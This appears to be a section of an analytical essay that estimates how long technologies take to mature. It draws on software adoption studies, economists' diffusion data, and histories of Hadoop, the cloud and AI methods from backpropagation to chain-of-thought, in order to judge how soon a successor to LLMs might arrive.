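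Redwine and Riddle also listed factors, some of which they considered so essential that trying to spread a technology without them was virtually pointless. The technology had to be thoroughly worked out, meet a clearly recognised need, and adapt to the habits of different users. Potential users also needed training with plenty of examples, reports of good experiences elsewhere, and managers who were committed to the change.

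Other factors affected only the speed. A technology spread more slowly if it was expensive or took a long time to learn, if contracts gave suppliers no reason to use it, or if workers felt threatened by a change to something they already did well. Technologies that were easy to modify also spread more slowly, because people stopped to alter them first. A technology spread faster if its inventors had succeeded before, if knowledgeable staff were available, or if the decision-makers understood modern software. Simple technologies and those that extended something familiar spread quickly. When there was already a strong unmet need, adoption was almost immediate.

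Nearly all of these concern adoption: managers, contracts, training and habits. They therefore bear mainly on the last 7.5 years of the average history. Hardly any would have shortened the 9.5 years before that, when researchers were still working out how to make the technology function. This is a gap for readers interested in AI, where the main uncertainty is about the research. The study focused on adoption because the Defense Department wanted to get existing methods into use. Even there, the two authors thought there was a limit to how far anyone could hurry the process.

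Two of the factors would have opposite effects on how quickly a successor to LLMs matures. A system that could do what LLMs cannot would meet plenty of unmet need, which favours speed. But a method from outside deep learning would not be a small extension of anything AI companies now use, which favours a slower pace.

### The "tire tracks" diagrams

A second line of evidence comes from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. In 1995 a committee of their National Research Council published a diagram of how research had led to new computing industries. It is known as the "tire tracks" diagram because of its long parallel bands, and later committees have redrawn it several times.

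The 2003 version, in the report *Innovation in Information Technology*, covers 19 areas, including graphics, relational databases and the World Wide Web. Each area has a track on a timeline, with one band for the years of university research and another for the years of industry research. Later changes in the track mark when commercial products arrived and when the area became a billion-dollar industry. Arrows between the bands show the movement of ideas and people, often in both directions. For example, a university group might take up a problem that began in a company's laboratory, and its graduates might then found a firm.

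The committee estimated that it usually took 10 to 15 years to get from research to the new product categories that became billion-dollar industries. This is shorter than the 15 to 20 years in the 1985 study, although creating a major industry sounds harder. Part of the difference may be that the two studies measured the time between different events. Selection surely explains another part, because the 1985 study included at least some technologies that were progressing slowly, while the committee's diagram included only areas that had led to an important industry or were well on the way to one.

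Studying only successes distorts estimates of how long technologies take to mature, however accurate the dates are. If researchers begin 100 lines of work, 20 might grow into large industries within 15 years while the other 80 fade out or are still struggling. A diagram of the successes would have 20 tracks, all complete within 15 years, and a reader might conclude that 15 years is enough. But someone who picked one of the 100 at the start would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing it succeed in that time. The diagram shows only how long the successes took, and a forecaster with a new method does not yet know whether it will succeed.

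Studies can also overstate how long a technology took to mature. Once an industry exists, a historian can trace it back through earlier and earlier work, and each step back makes the history longer. Parnas's 1974 observation looks like the beginning of software architecture only because of what people built on it twenty years later. This effect does not predictably offset the bias from leaving out slow and failed technologies.

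The committees' purpose was to show Congress and the public that government-funded university research had paid off and needed patience, rather than to estimate durations. A set of successes is appropriate for that purpose.

Later editions moved further away from measuring time. The 2012 report, *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology*, grouped the tracks into broad fields such as networking, databases, and artificial intelligence and robotics. It connected these fields to market sectors and well-known American companies, with thicker lines for markets that had grown to many billions of dollars. The new diagram shows better than the old one how much a field of research has contributed to the economy. But maturation times are harder to read from it, because a field like networking has no single proof of concept.

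The 2020 report *Information Technology Innovation* is subtitled *Resurgence, Confluence, and Continuing Impact*. Confluence means that progress in several fields comes together in one product, as in a smartphone. Resurgence means that a line of research becomes important again after a quiet period, as neural networks did. Both make it seem less natural to assign each technology a single duration. If a method was dormant for twenty years and then took off, its age can correctly be counted from the first paper or from the revival, and the two counts are useful for different forecasts. Byrnes's suggestion that the next paradigm may already be ten years old is about resurgence, or something close to it.

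### Studies of many technologies at once

Economists have studied much larger samples, though they usually measure a different interval. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. For each technology in each country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is the time from the technology's invention anywhere in the world to its adoption in that country. Few governments record when a technology is first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption date from how the technology's use grew in that country.

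The average lag was 45 years. This is not comparable with the 17 years for software, because most of the 45 years was the time an established technology took to spread to countries far from where it began, not the time it took to mature. For example, a railway engine could be dependable in Britain for decades before another country laid its first track.

Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This is the best-known evidence that lags have shortened, and the direction is plausible because news, goods and engineers travel faster than they did in 1850. The effect may be smaller than it appears, however, because censoring can produce a similar pattern. If a technology was invented thirty years before the data end, the data can't include a lag longer than thirty years. Countries that will take fifty years to adopt it are not yet counted, while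 the slow adopters of the steamship are.

A later article by Comin and Martí Mestieri, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), separates when countries adopt a technology from how much they use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use it. "Faster adoption" may therefore mean just that the first users appear sooner.

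Gross and colleagues (2018) measured an interval closer to the one a forecaster of AI would want. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, published in *Energy Policy*, they collected histories of technologies that supply or use energy and counted the years from invention to widespread commercial use, which includes maturation and much of diffusion. The results ranged from about 20 years to almost 70. Like the tire-tracks committees, they studied technologies that had reached the market.

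The energy industry changes slowly for reasons that may not apply to software. A new kind of power station needs factories, permits and a grid connection, and its owner has to wait decades to replace the old one, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy. But a successor to LLMs that needed a new type of chip would also depend on factories, so it might develop more like solar panels than like structured programming.

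The evidence that lags are shortening is thus mainly about how technologies spread. The economists' data include a technology only once people in a country use it enough for it to appear in statistics, and most of the research is over by then. The average adoption lag could have fallen even if the time technologies take to mature has stayed the same or grown.

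## What the record of big data and the cloud shows

Economists can count a technology only once people are using it. For big data and the cloud, engineers' papers and release notes also date the earlier stages, often to the day, and explain what problem each system solved. A forecaster can use these dates to defend almost any estimate of how long these technologies took to mature, from about one year to forty-seven.

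### Big data, from Google's file system to the decline of Hadoop

In the early 2000s Google kept its copy of the web on large numbers of cheap PCs, which often failed. *The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) described how the company stored data safely on these machines. The system cut each file into blocks of 64 megabytes and usually kept three copies of each block on different machines, so losing one disk did not lose any data. The largest installation held hundreds of terabytes on more than a thousand machines, and much of Google already relied on the system when the paper came out.

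Engineers still had to write programs that could run on all those machines at once. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, recalled that they and their colleagues had written hundreds of such programs over five years, for jobs like finding the most frequent searches of the day. The calculations were simple, but a mass of complicated code for dividing the work, moving the data and coping with breakdowns obscured them. MapReduce was a library that held the complicated part, so that a programmer had to supply only two short functions. Suppose the task is to list, for every web page, the pages that link to it:

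1. The library splits the stored pages into pieces and assigns each piece to a machine, preferably one that already has a copy on its disk.
2. The programmer's *map* function reads each page and writes down a pair for every link, consisting of the page the link leads to and the page it appears on.
3. The library sorts the pairs so that all those leading to the same page end up together.
4. The programmer's *reduce* function turns each group into a list.

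A master program keeps checking the machines, and if one stops responding, the master reassigns its work to another. In one test the system sorted about a terabyte of data in 891 seconds. When Dean and Ghemawat killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes partway through, the job took 933 seconds, only 5% longer.

Google engineers wrote the first version of MapReduce in February 2003. By late September 2004, the company had almost 900 MapReduce programs and had used them to rebuild the index behind its search engine. One part of the indexing code shrank from about 3,800 lines to 700, and a change that had taken a few months in the old system took a few days in the new one.

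Google published the idea but did not release the software. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who had been working on a free web crawler called Nutch since October 2002, wrote their own version, and Cutting split it off as a separate project, Hadoop, in early 2006. InformationWeek's *Hadoop At 10* (2016), the source for this account, dates the first release to September 2007. That seems wrong, because the project's own news list (Apache Software Foundation, 2006) lists version 0.1.0 on 2 April 2006.

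Yahoo put more than 300 person-years into making Hadoop dependable between 2006 and 2011, according to the book *Hadoop Blueprints*. In January 2012 the Apache Software Foundation (2012) announced version 1.0, which it called stable enough for businesses and "six years in the making". Yahoo was by then running Hadoop on more than 42,000 machines, so serious use had begun before Apache declared the software stable.

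Hadoop was poorly suited to many machine learning methods, which go through the same data dozens of times, because each MapReduce job reads its data from disk, goes through them once and writes out the result. *Spark* (2010), by Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues, presented a system that could keep the data in memory between passes. On a 29-gigabyte test, Hadoop took 127 seconds for every pass. Spark took longer on the first pass, at 174 seconds, but only 6 seconds on each later one. At these rates, thirty passes would take Hadoop about 63 minutes and Spark about 6.

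According to BigDATAwire (2015), Hadoop engineer Arun Murthy identified the project's dependence on batch jobs as a problem in 2006, but the developers did not push strongly to separate MapReduce from the rest of Hadoop until 2012. Their solution, YARN, let other programs, including Spark, share a Hadoop cluster.

Google also moved away from MapReduce. In BigDATAwire's *Google Re-Imagines MapReduce, Launches DataFlow* (2014), its infrastructure chief, Urs Hölzle, explains that the company had stopped using MapReduce "years ago" because it was cumbersome for long chains of steps and could not process data as they arrived. Some MapReduce code must have remained, since Hölzle announced the end of its use again in 2019 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Stops Using MapReduce*). *Evolving Dataflow to process massive datasets for machine learning* (Kulandaivel and Saglam, 2026) describes how Flume,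 the internal successor, is still changing and now sends only the steps that need AI chips to machines that have them.

Hadoop did not last long as a product. Stonebraker and Pavlo, in *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around* (2024), write that it "died about a decade ago". Many firms had spent heavily on Hadoop clusters and then found little interest in using them, and developers struggled to fit their programs into the map-and-reduce form. Both are database researchers who took part in a 2009 study in which conventional parallel databases outperformed Hadoop, so they are not neutral. But Meil, who is much fonder of Hadoop, agrees in *The Hadoop Ecosystem’s Continued Impact* that firms no longer favour setting up Hadoop clusters. *The Rise and Fall of Hadoop*, in Database Trends and Applications, adds that firms which moved their work to the cloud tended to move their data to the cheap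 storage there.

If Hadoop matured in 2012 and died around 2014, it was a mature product for about two years. Parts of it lasted much longer. Meil lists file formats and other components from the Hadoop years that are still widely used, and Stonebraker and Pavlo concede that modern databases adopted some of MapReduce's ways of handling growth and breakdowns. So when big data "matured" depends on whether one is tracking a single product or ideas that passed from one product to the next.

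### The cloud, from time-sharing to Kubernetes

The ideas behind the cloud are much older. A computer around 1960 cost too much to sit idle while one person thought about what to type. Time-sharing, which researchers at MIT demonstrated in 1961, solved this by switching the machine rapidly among many users. That year the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day be a public utility, like the telephone. Later in the decade IBM developed virtual machines, which let people run different operating systems on one computer without disturbing each other.

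In 2005, Amazon reviewed the storage behind its own shop, according to *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon S3* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. Most of the data, such as product pictures, needed a simple system in which a program asks for an item by name, but no existing system of that kind could grow large enough. Amazon opened its Simple Storage Service (S3) to outside customers on 14 March 2006. Its launch announcement, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), describes a deliberately minimal service in which customers could write, read and delete items of up to 5 gigabytes, for 15 cents per gigabyte a month.

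Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2006) then moved into processing power, announcing a trial version of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) on 24 August. Before this, a company had to buy or rent enough servers for its busiest day and leave them idle on other days. EC2 offered virtual machines at 10 cents an hour, using existing software called Xen to divide up the physical ones. The announcement, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, described a would-be customer who needed 15 to 20 machines to process brain scans, but only for a couple of hours every few weeks. It also suggested that someone might want to try "some radical new parallel processing algorithm for a week or two".

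*Amazon EC2 goes live, past its beta!* (Singh, 2008) reported in October 2008 that EC2 had dropped its beta label after two years. AWS's *Big Day for Amazon EC2* promised customers 99.95% availability. EC2 was still far from complete, with tools for spreading traffic over several machines, adding machines automatically and monitoring them all due the following year.

Hardly any of the cloud's ingredients were new. *Cloud Computing*, a 2009 technical report from Georgia Tech, identified billing as the key difference from older server rental, because customers could rent a thousand servers for one hour without a monthly contract. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an influential paper from the University of California, Berkeley, called the cloud "the long-held dream of computing as a utility". A Berkeley Lab news item, also titled *Above the Clouds*, quotes the paper's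 claim that it was unprecedented for customers to get resources on a large scale without paying extra for the scale. A thousand servers for an hour cost no more than one server for a thousand hours. The paper also listed ten obstacles to growth, including doubts about confidentiality and the difficulty of moving data between providers.

Docker and Kubernetes later solved problems that renting machines had not. By 2008, the Linux operating system could already isolate programs from each other in what are now called containers, but setting this up took expertise. Docker, which appeared in March 2013, made it easy. Companies then had thousands of containers to manage. Google had faced this problem a decade earlier and had built an internal system called Borg to solve it. Some of Borg's developers later worked on Kubernetes, which Google announced as free software in June 2014.

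Byrnes remembers people building these tools in about 2010–2015, which is accurate for Docker and Kubernetes, the two he named as good examples. But both built on a good deal of earlier work. Docker packaged features that Linux already had, and Kubernetes drew on ten years of experience with Borg.

### Nine answers to one question

The table measures big data and the cloud between nine pairs of events.

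| Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes announced, June 2014 | Kubernetes 1.0, July 2015 | 1.1 |
| First version of MapReduce at Google, February 2003 | Almost 900 programs in use there, September 2004 | 1.6 |
| EC2 trial opens, August 2006 | EC2 leaves trial, October 2008 | 2.2 |
| Hadoop becomes a separate project, February 2006 | Hadoop 1.0, January 2012 | 5.9 |
| MapReduce paper, December 2004 | Hadoop 1.0, January 2012 | 7.1 |
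| Work on Nutch begins, October 2002 | Hadoop 1.0, January 2012 | 9.3 |
| Borg in use at Google, about 2004 | Kubernetes 1.0, July 2015 | about 11 |
| EC2 trial opens, 2006 | 41% of EU firms pay for cloud services, 2021 | 15 |
| Time-sharing demonstrated, 1961 | EC2 leaves trial, 2008 | 47 |

The longest interval is more than forty times the shortest because the intervals cover different stages. The row that ends in 2021 includes diffusion, and the one that starts in 1961 includes decades when people had the idea of computing as a utility but lacked fast networks and cheap machines.

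Two of the rows come closest to measuring maturation time. MapReduce took about seven years, if Hadoop 1.0 was the dependable version, and EC2 took about two. Even these are imperfect measures. The MapReduce paper was the first public demonstration, but Google's search engine already depended on the system it described. Google had matured the method privately in under two years, and outsiders then needed seven to do the same without Google's code. Dating the start of MapReduce from published work alone therefore leaves out the period when Google did the hard part.

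In each of the short intervals, developers were repackaging technology that already worked. Kubernetes took a year from announcement to version 1.0 because Google had spent ten years learning how to manage containers. An AI method might mature as quickly after its announcement, but only if it extends existing methods.

The table also includes only successes, so it leaves out services that never matured. Sun Microsystems, for example, began renting out processors in 2006 too, at a dollar an hour, and gave up within a few years.

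### How many firms use them

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms about cloud computing, data analytics and AI in the same survey, which makes the three easier to compare. The survey covers firms with at least ten employees outside the financial sector. A firm counts as a cloud user if it pays for computing services delivered over the internet. It counts as a user of data analytics if its own staff or a contractor analyse data with software to find patterns, and as an AI user if it uses at least one technology from a list that includes speech recognition, text analysis and machine learning.

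In 2023, 45.2% of firms paid for cloud services, 33.2% did data analytics and 8.0% used AI. The share paying for cloud services had risen from 19% in 2014 to 41% in 2021. The share using AI then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025.

AI therefore gained 12 percentage points in two years, while the cloud took seven years to gain 22. AI may be spreading about twice as fast, but part of the reason is that the cloud came first. A firm in 2014 often had to move its files and retrain its staff before it could use the cloud for much, whereas a firm in 2025 could start using a language model by opening a web page that runs on somebody else's servers.

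The percentages also don't show how much each firm uses the technology. A company that pays for web-based email counts as a cloud user, as does one that has closed its own data centre. A company counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses AI, to transcribe meetings. Employees who use a chatbot on their own accounts may not be counted. Firms that reported using AI in 2025 also often meant technology that was not on sale in 2021.

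Most importantly, the survey measures only how widely firms use the technology. The share of EU firms using cloud computing passed 40% fifteen years after EC2 opened, but for thirteen of those years EC2 had been dependable enough for Amazon to guarantee it.

### The popular comparison

Jamie Dobson, who founded a consultancy that helps companies move to the cloud, writes in TechChannel News' *Are we expecting too much from AI too soon?* that the cloud "took decades to reach maturity". He notes that Amazon launched its first cloud services in 2006 and that serious competitors gained ground only around 2013. He thinks the cloud has only recently settled into practical, widespread use. AI will probably need less time, he writes, "perhaps less than 20 years", because it captures the public imagination and attracts massive investment.

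Most of the article is about why firms were slow, and this is its strongest part. Dobson argues that the technology was never enough. Managers had to know which of their problems the cloud could solve, engineers had to know when to use a container as well as how to run one, and staff needed room to experiment and make mistakes. Finance departments had to plan for a new kind of spending. A company that buys servers approves one large purchase every few years, but in the cloud any engineer can run up a bill overnight, so firms need new controls. Dobson expects AI to require the same changes and others, such as paying to clean the firm's data and to keep its models current.

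All of these claims are plausible and agree with what Redwine and Riddle found in 1985 about training and committed managers. They come from a consultant who sells help with such changes, but he has also watched many firms attempt them.

Dobson's claim about the number of years is much weaker. By his dates, the cloud went from its first services to widespread use in less than two decades, so "decades" makes sense only if the count begins before 2006, perhaps with time-sharing. He also does not say when AI's twenty years begin. They ended long ago if they started with the founding of the field in 1956, they run until 2042 if they started with ChatGPT in 2022, and they have not started if they depend on a method that nobody has invented yet.

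In Bitmasons' *Why AI reminds me of cloud computing*, industry analyst Gordon Haff draws a different lesson, that people who correctly expected the cloud to be important still got many of the details wrong. They thought it would be a utility, that it would reliably save money, and that security would be the main difference between it and a firm's own machines. Haff offers no timetable for AI, but he expects today's predictions of what it will look like in five or ten years to miss important details in the same way. When a reader complained that "expect the unexpected" is obvious, Haff replied that he meant something a little stronger, that people will look back and find they got it completely wrong.

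Haff's version depends less on the comparison, so it is easier to defend. In 2009, Armbrust and colleagues, who knew the subject as well as anyone, described the cloud as a utility, which Haff says it never became. If well-informed people could misjudge the nature of a technology already on sale, forecasts about a successor to LLMs should have even wider margins of error.

### Building out a known design and developing a new method

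In the timetable, Dobson treats the cloud and AI as the same kind of project. They are alike in some respects, but the companies that built the cloud were mostly expanding and packaging designs they had good reason to think would work, which is a different task from getting a new AI method to work at all.

The developers of cloud computing and Hadoop knew that what they were building was feasible. When Amazon opened EC2, IBM's virtual machines had shown for decades that one computer could run programs for several customers. The open questions were about price, scale and trust. The Hadoop developers had even stronger evidence, since Google's paper described a finished system and reported how well it ran. They still needed six years and hundreds of person-years, so knowing that a system is feasible does not guarantee that it can be built quickly. But Yahoo could commit about a hundred people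 to Hadoop because it was fairly sure of getting something useful. The inventors of a new AI method have no such assurance. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that a particular method will produce it.

Money also has a more predictable effect on infrastructure than on research. Amazon required S3's design to let engineers fix any bottleneck by adding machines. AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* (2026) reports that the service started with about one petabyte of space on roughly 400 storage machines and now holds hundreds of exabytes, more than a hundred thousand times as much. The price fell from 15 cents per gigabyte to slightly over 2 cents. A research group with ten times the budget can run more experiments, but it may not find a crucial missing idea ten times sooner, or at all.

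This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because some AI methods reach a stage at which more spending helps almost as much as it did for S3. Allen (2017), in *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves*, thought that AI had more potential for innovation than the cloud because its development was open and decentralised. Cloud platforms needed so much hardware that a few rich companies controlled them, whereas an AI researcher could publish an idea after a few months' work with a little code. That was fair in 2017 but is badly out of date for leading language models, on which companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars. From about 2018, developers had a design that kept improving as they added chips and data, so a large part of the work was build-out. Byrnes's example of seven years of LLM progress mostly covers this later stage, so it is better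 evidence of what happens once more spending improves a method than of how long a method takes to reach that stage.

Early versions of the cloud were useful despite being crude. EC2 at first offered one type of virtual machine, and an ordinary account could run no more than twenty at a time. AWS (2021) later counted over four hundred types. The first version was enough for the brain-scan researcher, and his fees helped to pay for the next one. Language models have also earned money long before anybody would call them AGI. A successor to LLMs might find this harder, because its first prototypes would have to compete with models that companies have been improving for years. A prototype that did everything worse than an LLM would have no customers, so its inventors would depend on funders who were willing to wait.

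Spark's history suggests a way around this. Spark was slower than Hadoop at a single pass through the data but so much faster at repeated passes that one group of users had a reason to switch. Meil reports that it had become the dominant system of its kind a decade later. A new AI method that beat LLMs at even one valuable task, such as learning from very few examples, could spread in the same way.

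The builders of the cloud also knew what they had to deliver, whereas nobody can write a comparable specification for AGI. Amazon's guarantee for EC2 allowed roughly four hours of failure a year, which anyone could check by timing the outages. S3 has to return the same data when a customer asks for it by the same name. Because that requirement is so precise, engineers have been able to rewrite all the code that handles requests while programs from 2006 continue to work.

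AI differs most from big data and the cloud in reliability. Google and Amazon built dependable services out of undependable machines by keeping spare copies and repeating failed work. This works because a broken machine stops answering, which is easy to notice, and because another machine will usually not break at the same point. A language model that misreads a contract still returns a fluent paragraph, and a second copy of the model may misread the same clause in the same way. Dean and Ghemawat met a small version of this problem when one record crashed every machine that tried to process it. Repeating the work did not help, so their library had to skip the record. The cloud's methods carry over well to AI tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs in a formal language, because the computer can reject bad attempts and the model can try again. For other tasks,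 developers have to make the model itself more accurate instead of relying on spare hardware.

The causes of delay also differed. Missing features, worries about confidentiality, unfamiliar contracts and a shortage of trained staff delayed the cloud. Hadoop also suffered from an early design decision that its developers took six years to undo, and from customers who had bought it without a clear use for it. A new AI method could face all of these problems once it works. Before then, it faces other obstacles, such as experiments that fail for unknown reasons or chips that better suit an older, competing method.

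The part of the cloud's timetable that could carry over to AI begins when a product exists. It is reasonable to expect a year or two between a public trial and a service with guarantees, as with EC2, and a much longer period in which firms change their budgets, skills and habits. A successor to LLMs may still spread faster than the cloud, which took fifteen years to reach 41% of EU firms. If customers could reach the new system through the accounts and software they already use for language models, many could switch in an afternoon, although they would still need time to learn what to trust it with.

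The earlier part of the timetable does not apply to inventing or perfecting a method. Hadoop's seven years began with a published description of a working system, which the inventors of a new paradigm will not have. The forty-seven years from time-sharing to EC2 were largely a wait for cheaper machines and faster networks, which today's researchers already have.

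## How long individual AI methods took from first paper to wide use

Most AI methods began as an idea and a small experiment, so a successor to LLMs would develop more like them than like Hadoop. Each method has a first paper, a demonstration that convinced outsiders, and a first product in wide use. The dates of almost all these events are debatable, and the figures people quote for how long a method took differ mostly because they choose different dates.

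### Backpropagation and AlexNet

The hard part of training a neural network is finding out which weights to change. Backpropagation does this with one run forward through the network and one pass back, which together take about as much computation as three forward runs. The backward pass starts with the error at the output and works out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. Changing each weight slightly in turn to see whether the error falls would take a million runs for one small improvement in a network with a million weights.

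Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, worked out the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970 while studying rounding errors in long calculations. He did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos suggested using the method in learning systems in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams convinced other researchers by showing in *Nature* that the inner layers of a network could discover useful features by themselves. One of their networks learned facts about two family trees, and some of its units came to represent a person's generation, although generations were not labelled in the data.

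In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten postcodes. American banks began using a descendant of it in 1996, ten years after the paper that popularised backpropagation, to read millions of cheques a day.

Ordinary photographs were much harder, and most researchers spent the 1990s and 2000s on other kinds of machine learning. These were held back by the need for people to prepare the data. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a medical scan, which somebody had to translate into features such as "inflammation" before a program could learn from it. Deep networks could find the features themselves, but they needed a great many labelled examples and a lot of computing power. Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs,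 in 2009, and GPUs supplied the computing power.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at the object in a photograph. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, missed 15.3% of the time, and the next-best entry missed 26.2%. Google hired the three of them in 2013 and within months was using a similar network to search its users' photos.

The obstacles to the method changed over time. Until 1986, hardly anyone had connected the mathematics with neural networks. After that, the main obstacles were too little data and computing power, though AlexNet also depended on newer ideas, including a simpler type of unit that made large networks learn several times faster. Lack of interest probably added some years too, because few people were left to retry the method as computers improved.

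### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017 to improve machine translation. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, whereas earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, which left most of a GPU idle. The transformer uses an attention mechanism, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added to an older type of translation network in 2014.

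OpenAI's GPT-1 followed in June 2018. The company trained a transformer to predict the next word in several thousand books, then trained it a little more on each of 12 language tests, and beat the previous best result on nine of them. GPT-3, in May 2020, had about 1,500 times as many weights as GPT-1 and often needed no extra training. A user could type a few examples of a task, and the model would continue the pattern. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022.

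*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about how soon a successor to LLMs might arrive, calls ChatGPT the first commercially successful transformer project. It puts the gap between the first transformer paper and ChatGPT at five years and attributes most of that to scaling up. But Google began using a transformer called BERT to interpret searches in October 2019. If that counts as wide use, the gap was a little over two years.

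At least one idea was also missing in 2020, because GPT-3 continued text rather than doing what a user asked. OpenAI later trained the model to follow requests by having people rank its answers and rewarding it for the kind they preferred. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Diffusion models for images

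Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues described diffusion models in March 2015, borrowing the mathematics from physics. The method has two halves:

1. Take a real picture and add a little random noise, again and again, until only static is left.
2. Train a network to undo one of these steps, by showing it noisy pictures and having it estimate what the noise was.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

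The first images from diffusion models were small and blurry, and for five years most image-generation researchers worked on a different method, in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training of diffusion models and produced images as good as those from the other method. Other groups then found ways to guide the process with a written description and to run it on a compressed version of the image, which reduced the computation enough for a home computer. By August 2022 the public could use Midjourney and download Stable Diffusion.

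Diffusion took seven years to go from the first paper to wide use, but only two from the demonstration. Much of the first five years can be explained by neglect and by techniques that had not yet been worked out. Progress in the last two also depended on data, because a system that makes pictures from written descriptions has to learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Diffusion is now a standard way to make images and video, although OpenAI's main image generator since 2025 has worked more like a language model.

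### Deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, using a deep neural network to choose the actions or judge how good they are. Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined reinforcement learning with a rather shallow network in 1992. His program, TD-Gammon, played backgammon against itself until it was nearly as good as the best human players. Other researchers had trouble repeating the success in other games, and interest faded.

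Reinforcement learning regained attention in December 2013, when the London company DeepMind used it to train a network on seven Atari video games. The network received only the screen images and the score, and it beat an expert human player on three of the games. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

Reinforcement learning took much longer to reach products, because most jobs lack the clear score and unlimited practice that a game provides. In DeepMind's fuller study of 2015, the program practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, which would not be possible with a real power station. The method first reached a mass market in 2022, as one stage in the training of ChatGPT. It is now a large part of training language models, though the lack of a clear score still limits its use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon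 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

### Written step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting went from first paper to wide use faster than the other successful methods. In November 2021 a group at Google trained a language model to write its intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. Two months later Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, found that a large model could do this without extra training. When they put eight worked examples before each question, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from about 18% to 57%.

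OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely available model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in this way. It solved 74% of the problems in a hard high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model.

Training LLMs to reason went from first paper to wide use in less than three years, largely because researchers could build on existing models. They still had to find a training method that rewarded good reasoning, and mathematics and code had plenty of problems with checkable answers.

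Reasoning models also had a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around when these models appeared in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks whose results are hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Those figures hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning.

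### Slow and failed cases

**Expert systems**, which Redwine and Riddle's study calls knowledge-based systems, began with DENDRAL in 1965. They applied rules, typically of the form "if the patient is very pale, suspect excess bilirubin". The best-known demonstration was Mycin, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside experts approved 65% of Mycin's recommendations and at most 62.5% of any Stanford specialist's. No hospital used Mycin routinely. But from 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment relied on an expert system called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders.

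Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, getting reliable knowledge out of experts could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense alone often gave strange results when combined with many others. The programs also made mistakes of common sense. By the late 1980s researchers were moving to machine learning, which became practical as databases and the internet supplied data. Expert systems survived in narrow uses, such as the many hand-written rules still found in business software, but not as a route to general intelligence.

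Early progress on **driverless cars** was more misleading. By 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich had a van driving itself along an empty motorway. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in a second race nineteen months later. Extrapolating from those two results would have led people to expect driverless taxis very soon.

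Waymo, which began as a project at Google in 2009, first let the general public in Phoenix ride without a driver in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving 250,000 paid rides a week, still in only a few American cities. The desert course that driverless cars completed in 2005 had no pedestrians or roadworks, and the following years went mostly into handling rare situations and showing that the cars were safe. Showing safety takes a long time because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, and still stopped funding it in 2024.

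**The neural Turing machine** never became a product. Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind introduced it in October 2014 as a network that could read from and write to a separate memory, like an ordinary computer. It learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting lists, from examples. An improved version, published in *Nature* in 2016, could plan routes on the London Underground after training on random maps. Researchers admired the work, but the networks were slow and hard to train, and the transformer soon provided an easier way to look things up in a long text. Capsule networks, a 2017 design from Hinton's group, did not reach wide use either.

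### The dates side by side

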